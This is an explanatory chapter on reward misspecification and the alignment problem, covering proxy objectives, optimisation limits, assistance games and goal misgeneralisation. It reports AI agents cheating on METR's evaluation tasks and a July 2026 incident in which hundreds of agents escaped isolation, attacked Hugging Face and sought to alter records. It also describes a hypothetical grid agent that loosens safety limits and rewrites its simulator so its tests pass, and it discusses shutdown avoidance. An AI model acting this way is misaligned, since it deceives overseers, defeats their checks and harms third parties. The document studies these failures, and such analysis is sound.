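An audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues gives some evidence of whether people mind what a flawed objective does to them, which simulated cars can't. In February 2023, they collected tweets from the timelines of about 800 users as ranked by the company's algorithm, which favoured tweets likely to get engagement such as likes and replies. They also collected the tweets the same users would have seen in reverse chronological order. The users then rated tweets from both sets.

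Among political tweets, 62% of those selected by the engagement-based algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's selections and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the selected tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets, where the social stakes were probably highest.

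Stated preferences are also a proxy. When the researchers reordered tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users might also have seen fewer opposing views. A platform that cares about public debate would have to add exposure to opposing views as a separate objective, since neither engagement nor satisfaction measures it. The audit compared two timelines at one point in time, so it can't show whether the ranking became more harmful as the algorithm improved.

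### When a test score is the target

Reward hacking also affects tests of language models. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

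No rule for scoring a model that cheats is neutral. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 25. Counting the cheating as success gives 75%, but rewards the exploit. Counting it as failure gives 60%, but implies that the model cannot do tasks it never tried to do honestly. Leaving those tasks out gives 60 of 85, or 71%, but requires assuming that they were no harder than the rest. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could do without cheating has to remove the loophole and run the tasks again.

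### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies for a flawed reward limit how far the system can optimise it. They are unsuitable for a system that has failed to learn, like the robot with the 5-point pit, which needed to search more.

A common method is to keep the new policy close to a trusted one, such as current medical practice. The system maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its choices depart from those of the trusted policy π₀. For a single decision, the best policy is

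π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β).

Suppose the trusted policy takes an ordinary action worth 1 point 99.9% of the time, and otherwise takes an action that a scoring fault values at 10. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the new policy takes the faulty action 89% of the time. With β = 3, it does so only 2% of the time. But a new treatment that really was worth 10 points, and that the trusted policy used just as rarely, would also be used only 2% of the time, because the formula depends only on an action's score and how often the trusted policy takes it. If the fault were worth 100 points, the team would need β = 33 to keep the faulty action at 2%, and the new policy would then use the real 10-point treatment hardly more often than the trusted policy does. This kind of penalty therefore works poorly against heavy-tailed errors.

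In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as an exponential reweighting of this sort and warns that it can amplify misspecification when the learned reward differs from true quality.

A quantilizer, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to plain reward maximisation, sets a firmer limit. It ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by reward and picks at random from the top share (the top 10%, for example), weighting each action by how often the trusted policy would take it. No action can become more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, however large the error in its reward, so the faulty action stays at or below 1%. However, the system never settles on the single best action, even when the reward is correct.

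Small changes in individual actions can also add up to very different situations. In later work on the traffic, lockdown and insulin tasks, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues found that limiting changes in the situations the new policy visited worked better than limiting changes in its actions.

A trusted policy can also help detect hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested detectors that flag a policy for acting differently from a trusted one. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector for each of five groups of policies scored between 71% and 89%. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one group, so a team would not know in advance which one to use.

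Early stopping means ending training before the system has fully optimised the proxy. On the invented ward, the right time to stop is when the idle hours run out. The specified reward keeps rising after that point, so the team needs some measure of the true objective, even an occasional one, such as a weekly interview with a few patients. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting point, a divergence penalty improved the judges' score for their language models little more than early stopping did. Stopping early takes little work, but it gives up any real gains that would have come later, and a sudden shift can occur between two measurements.

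Another remedy gives less weight to rewards that are uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores an action as

μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

at the settings used in the experiments. Here μ is its average estimated value, σₘ measures disagreement among five copies of the learning system, and σₕ measures disagreement among human annotators. An action with an estimated value of 4 and a total disagreement of 1 scores 2, so the system would prefer a certain 3.

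Singha tested this in a grid with three traps that looked rewarding but were harmful. In the last 100 episodes, a standard algorithm visited the traps about 4,290 times and the new method 274 times, a fall of 93.6%. The new method took two to three times as much computation to train. The result is weaker evidence than the size of the fall implies, because the annotators were simulated and Singha gave one of them much noisier opinions about the traps than about anything else, so their disagreement marked the places to avoid. That doesn't explain the whole effect, since in a smaller grid, discounting by the copies' disagreement alone still cut trap visits from about 16 to 4.

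Other results raise doubts about whether the robot did its task. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but the same table gives an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0, a difference of 13.1. A robot that wandered for all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, would also have a true return of −4.0.

The formula is itself flawed when values are negative, because uncertainty then raises an action's score. An action worth −10 with a total disagreement of 4 scores −2, so it ranks above an action worth −3 with no disagreement, even though it is more dangerous. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. Many of a hospital's rewards are negative, so it would need a version that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

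Disagreement between models also reveals only some errors. Several copies of the American software that used health costs as a measure of health needs would probably have given the same results, so there would have been no uncertainty to discount.

Constraints remove exploits directly, but only those that someone already knows about. Osei wrote the cleaning robot's penalty for two known ways of fooling its sensor, so the penalty would not have applied to a third. In Singha's grid, a standard constrained method visited the traps about 4,300 times, as often as the unconstrained algorithm, presumably because its constraint did not describe the traps.

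Removing the exploit may also leave the system unable to find a good policy. In an early version of Osei's experiment, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations of cleaning without hiding dirt in the robot's memory. The penalty still applied, but the amount of dirt the robot delivered fell back towards the level of the robot trained on the sensor alone. Hiding dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long sequence that random exploration rarely completes. Osei solved this by storing the demonstrations separately so that new experience could not overwrite them.

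## From reward design to the alignment problem

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Many researchers think that a bandit with a bad reward is a small case of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. People cannot fully write down what they want.
2. An AI system optimises the objective that people wrote down or that it learned from them.
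3. A capable optimiser reaches outcomes that its designers did not foresee.
4. Those outcomes are often bad by the true objective.

If all four hold, making a system more capable without improving its objective makes it more dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad quotes an extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system gives everyone alive tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

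### Writing down what people want

For handwritten rewards, the evidence for the first premise is good. About half the experts in Booth and colleagues' study failed to specify the reward correctly for a game, though they had only four numbers to set. Learning the reward from people brings a related problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix people's ends with the means they expect to work. Suppose patients prefer treatments with more check-ups because they expect check-ups to keep them healthy. A reward learned from their choices may give credit for the check-ups themselves, and a system that maximises it would book check-ups for people who don't need them.

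An incomplete objective can still be safe. A chess program's reward leaves out nearly everything people care about, but the program can only move pieces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system.

Thorstad objects that capable systems may not need a complete formula, because language models already understand a lot about morality. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right reasons.

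This is a good objection to Russell's example, but a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

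### Unforeseen outcomes, and how bad they are

Simple systems already find solutions that their designers did not expect. Thorstad mentions one that had to minimise the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and earned reward for the height of the red brick's top. It turned the red brick on its end instead.

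These failures did no harm, and a designer can fix each one by changing the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept both points but argue that designers can patch a failure only after identifying it, and that a capable system has too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both its reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

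The fourth premise is harder to assess because "bad" is so broad. As Thorstad notes, a system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, but not worryingly so. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything. He argues that no known example comes close to showing misalignment this severe.

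Some researchers have tried to derive the danger mathematically. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or enter a room where it can stay in either of two places. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. The three final states can be ranked in six ways. Being off ranks first in two of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other four.

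In his best reply, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two, Dreamland is the better choice under 98% of assignments. If the counting argument works, designers can make robots safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a clever robot would regard all 98 states as much the same, we can infer little from the number of states about whether it would accept being switched off.

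In either case, the theorem counts possible rewards without showing which ones training is likely to produce. Thorstad also points out that finding power useful is different from seeking it by any means. Most people could use more money, but they don't rob banks, because they value other things too. These objections weaken the case for expecting human disempowerment more than they weaken the fourth premise. That premise requires only that unforeseen outcomes are often bad, and an outcome can be bad, as the attack on Hugging Face was, without being a catastrophe for humanity.

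### How many bits a safe reward needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues more directly for the fourth premise. An outcome o is a complete course of events, and its true reward r\*(o) lies between −1 and 1. The designers can't write r\* exactly, so they give the agent a proxy r̂. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

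Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. Training a system to imitate a person's actions instead uses an objective that scores the actions themselves.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values:

- The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm.
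- The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward from a capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to people's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something people would barely recognise.

They set a safety threshold V† between the two and count anything below it as catastrophic. This definition is loose, because a threshold at V₀ would make even a slightly harmful agent catastrophic. A follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), measures catastrophe by degree instead. It compares the agent's performance with the value of deploying no agent and the value of a simple course of events unrelated to people's preferences. In the paper's grid example, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone about half the benefit of how people had shaped the world. By this measure, a robot that knocks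 over a vase has undone almost none of that benefit.

The theorem uses the earlier definition. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then under certain assumptions

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/α) × D(V† ‖ q), where
D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits the proxy contains about the true reward. The designers have to supply at least that much information, whether they write code or collect human judgements. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. α is the highest attainability of any outcome. The baseline q is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best unrelated reward.

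With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01,

D = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.3 bits.

A simple case shows why the theorem divides this by attainability. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and the outcomes are divided among a million boxes. The agent will be able to reach the outcomes in only one box, but the designers don't know which. For a 50% chance of a safe outcome, their reward has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of the boxes. Raising the chance of a safe first choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits per box, so the whole reward needs at least 2.3 million bits.

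| Attainability | Minimum information | Equivalent amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. At one answer a minute, a person working full time would need about 19 years to provide 2.3 million bits. That is far too much work for a clinic, but a large AI company could hire enough people to do it. At one in a billion, it would take one person about 19,000 years.

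The bound also rises as safe outcomes become rarer, though slowly. Lowering q from 0.01 to one in a million raises D from 2.3 to only about 9 bits. For the grid's coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the terabytes are for describing one exact sequence of prompts, data and logs. Designers who would accept any safe outcome need that much information only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

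### What the theorem depends on

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that a blackout at 2:00 pm is bad learns nothing about a blackout at 2:01 pm. No real objective works like this, a limitation that Marklund and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across categories. The formula stays the same, except that α is now the attainability of a whole category. For example, if a category contains a million outcomes and the agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each one, it has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one. The bound then falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7.

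Marklund and colleagues keep the bound high by assuming that the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable. This assumption seems reasonable for "someone cures every cancer", which may be impossible by any route. It fits "the grid keeps running and its safety limits stay in place" poorly, because there are many ways to achieve that, and if one fails another may work.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues' own follow-up gives reasons to doubt this. People have long changed the world to suit themselves, and evolution has adapted them to the world. Human lungs, for example, are suited to the oxygen in the air. An agent that mostly leaves things alone can therefore reach outcomes much better than arbitrary ones.

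The theorem shows that a fixed proxy can fail because an agent is competent, without malice or malfunction. Whether a real system will fail this way depends on how attainable its safe outcomes are and how well its reward generalises. Nobody has measured either for a general-purpose AI system.

### Limited optimisation

The same work contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They use a divergence penalty to keep the agent close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies. A higher weight λ on the proxy reward means stronger optimisation.

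They prove that for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy with at most that much information does better than V₀ at some λ above zero. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out to be better than others.

The clinic's two reminders lead to attendance of 5% and 8%. If the clinic doesn't know which is better and chooses at random, attendance averages 6.5%. Suppose a weak proxy has a 60% chance of favouring the better reminder, and the system sends the proxy's favourite only 60% of the time. The system then sends the better reminder 52% of the time, and average attendance rises by only 0.06 percentage points, to 6.56%.

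Goldilocks' Law shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist, not how to find them or how much designers would gain. Marklund and colleagues also note that limiting a system's capabilities limits its benefits, and suggest letting the system keep learning what people want while it acts.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model of a system that keeps learning in this way. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) writes the reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is the human's goal. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it after every human action:

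new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(aᴴ | s, θ).

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about the goal. An assistance game treats everything the person does as evidence.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking someone who always approves good plans and rejects bad ones is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards highly rated single answers and so discourages clarifying questions. An assistant in an assistance game also gains nothing by deceiving people, because its performance depends on the true reward rather than their ratings.

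As the robot becomes more confident, it loses its reason to ask. Suppose the person judges plans wrongly 5% of the time, and the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth about 9.4, so the robot acts. This is the right choice if its confidence is justified, but that confidence depends on P(aᴴ | s, θ), its model of how people behave. If the model is wrong, the robot can become confident in the wrong goal and stop asking. *AssistanceZero* describes the need for a model of human behaviour as a challenge, and notes that earlier models could differ a lot from real people.

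Another difficulty is that the person is assumed to know θ. A patient choosing between six drowsy months and four alert ones may not have a settled preference for the robot to learn. A game with one person also leaves out conflicts between stakeholders, so designers would still have to choose a welfare function.

Finding good strategies is also hard. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game in which the person sees something about the world that the assistant can't. Over many rounds, their algorithms earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint strategy would, and they prove that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. By their formula, halving the shortfall from that 63% level takes about 16 times as many rounds. The person also has to follow an algorithm,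 which few patients would do.

These limits don't rule out useful assistants, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case can still have manageable instances. *AssistanceZero* reports solving complex assistance games in practice. Still, assistance games only move part of the specification problem from the reward to the model of the person.

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

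So far, we have assumed that a system pursues the reward used to train it. In goal misgeneralisation, a system earns high reward during training but learns a different goal, so it behaves wrongly in new situations. In a well-known example described on OpenAI's alignment blog, a system earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

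The reward in that example was correct. "Get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward in every training level, so a better reward formula would not have helped. The designers needed training levels with the coin in other places. Similarly, Thorstad describes a system that was trained to open chests with keys but also learned to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

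The essay *Reward Function Design* explains how this can happen in systems that plan. Such a system often judges a plan by its learned estimate of future reward, because the actual reward comes only after it carries out the plan. The estimate may be accurate for familiar plans but wrong for new ones. The essay compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though taking it would feel rewarding. People may approve of that choice, but a programmer would be alarmed if an AI system avoided the experiences meant to correct it. If the system plans to copy itself to another computer, a correction afterwards may come too late.

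Thorstad replies that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as training covers more situations, and that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. A language model can easily explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. More varied training should help, as it would have in the coin example. It helps less when two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the designers can safely create.

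### Do trained systems pursue reward?

One goal that fits almost all training data is getting a high score. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems don't generally learn this goal. In the methods he had in mind, called policy-gradient methods, the algorithm makes an action more likely if high reward followed it:

change in the policy ∝ reward × the direction that makes the action more likely.

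The reward changes the system's habits, but the system doesn't need to want reward or even represent it. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A later note limits Turner's essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

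The bandits in clinics use Thompson sampling, which optimises reward by design, so there is little dispute about whether they aim for reward. The question matters most for large neural networks, because no one can read their goals from the code. Reward hacking doesn't settle it, because a system can learn to exploit a loophole without aiming for reward itself.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of what language models pursue. A model that aims for the grader's approval and one that aims to do the task behave identically when the grader rewards good work. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained models on invented documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. The behavior the models believed would be rewarded conflicted with what users or developers wanted,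 and the researchers measured how often the models chose each.

The tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement learning. To check the method, the researchers also tested a model they had deliberately trained to hack rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

The upward trend is the best evidence so far against a strong version of Turner's claim. But a model can side with the grader more often without reliably choosing reward over the task, so these models may not meet his definition of a reward optimiser. The two findings are compatible if training produces a mixture of motives.

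Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possibilities, such as a system that seeks reinforcement for each individual action, or one that seeks to be deployed, whatever reward it gets. The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit any simple account. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. That sounds like reward-seeking. Yet some agents risked failing their own task by joining experiments to get information for the group, which a system that cared only about its own score would not do.

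Turner's claim therefore weakens the second premise, but it doesn't imply that AI systems are safe. If he is right, designers can't assume that a better reward will produce a system with better goals, and if he is wrong, a system may learn to satisfy its grader at its users' expense.

### From a clinic's bandit to a general agent

Some lessons from the clinic apply to any system that learns from reward. More data won't correct a proxy that ranks the options wrongly, so someone has to compare the proxy's rankings with what people want, and judge the system by a measure it wasn't trained on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that when something goes wrong, people find out whether the specification, the learning, the execution or a combination caused it, instead of automatically blaming the objective.

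A bandit's fixed set of actions doesn't carry over to an agent that writes and runs code, which can combine simple actions in more ways than anyone could list. A bandit that chooses among five reminders can't write a sixth. With a finite list of policies, a useful proxy that is impossible to hack nearly always exists, and staff can compare all five average results by hand. The bound from the specification theorem is also small for this bandit. If the only outcomes are an attended or a missed appointment, attainability is at least 0.95, because message X makes a missed appointment 95% likely. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the bound is then at most about 2.5 bits.

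The bandit is also limited in what it can affect. The worst reminder can cause patients to miss their appointments, but it can't change how the clinic records attendance. The imagined grid agent could rewrite its own simulator, and the agents in the July incident looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. A ban on particular actions is much harder to enforce on systems that can interfere with the evidence.

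In one respect, a clinic can be more dangerous than the theorem suggests. Marklund and colleagues assume that an uninformed policy does little harm because causing a catastrophe takes skill. That may be true of a robot that falls over, but a system with direct control of a drug pump could kill a patient by acting at random. A hospital therefore has to guard against incompetence from the first dose.

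How well people can review a system depends on how much they have to read. A nurse can read five reminders before a trial starts, but to investigate the July incident, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and they still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.
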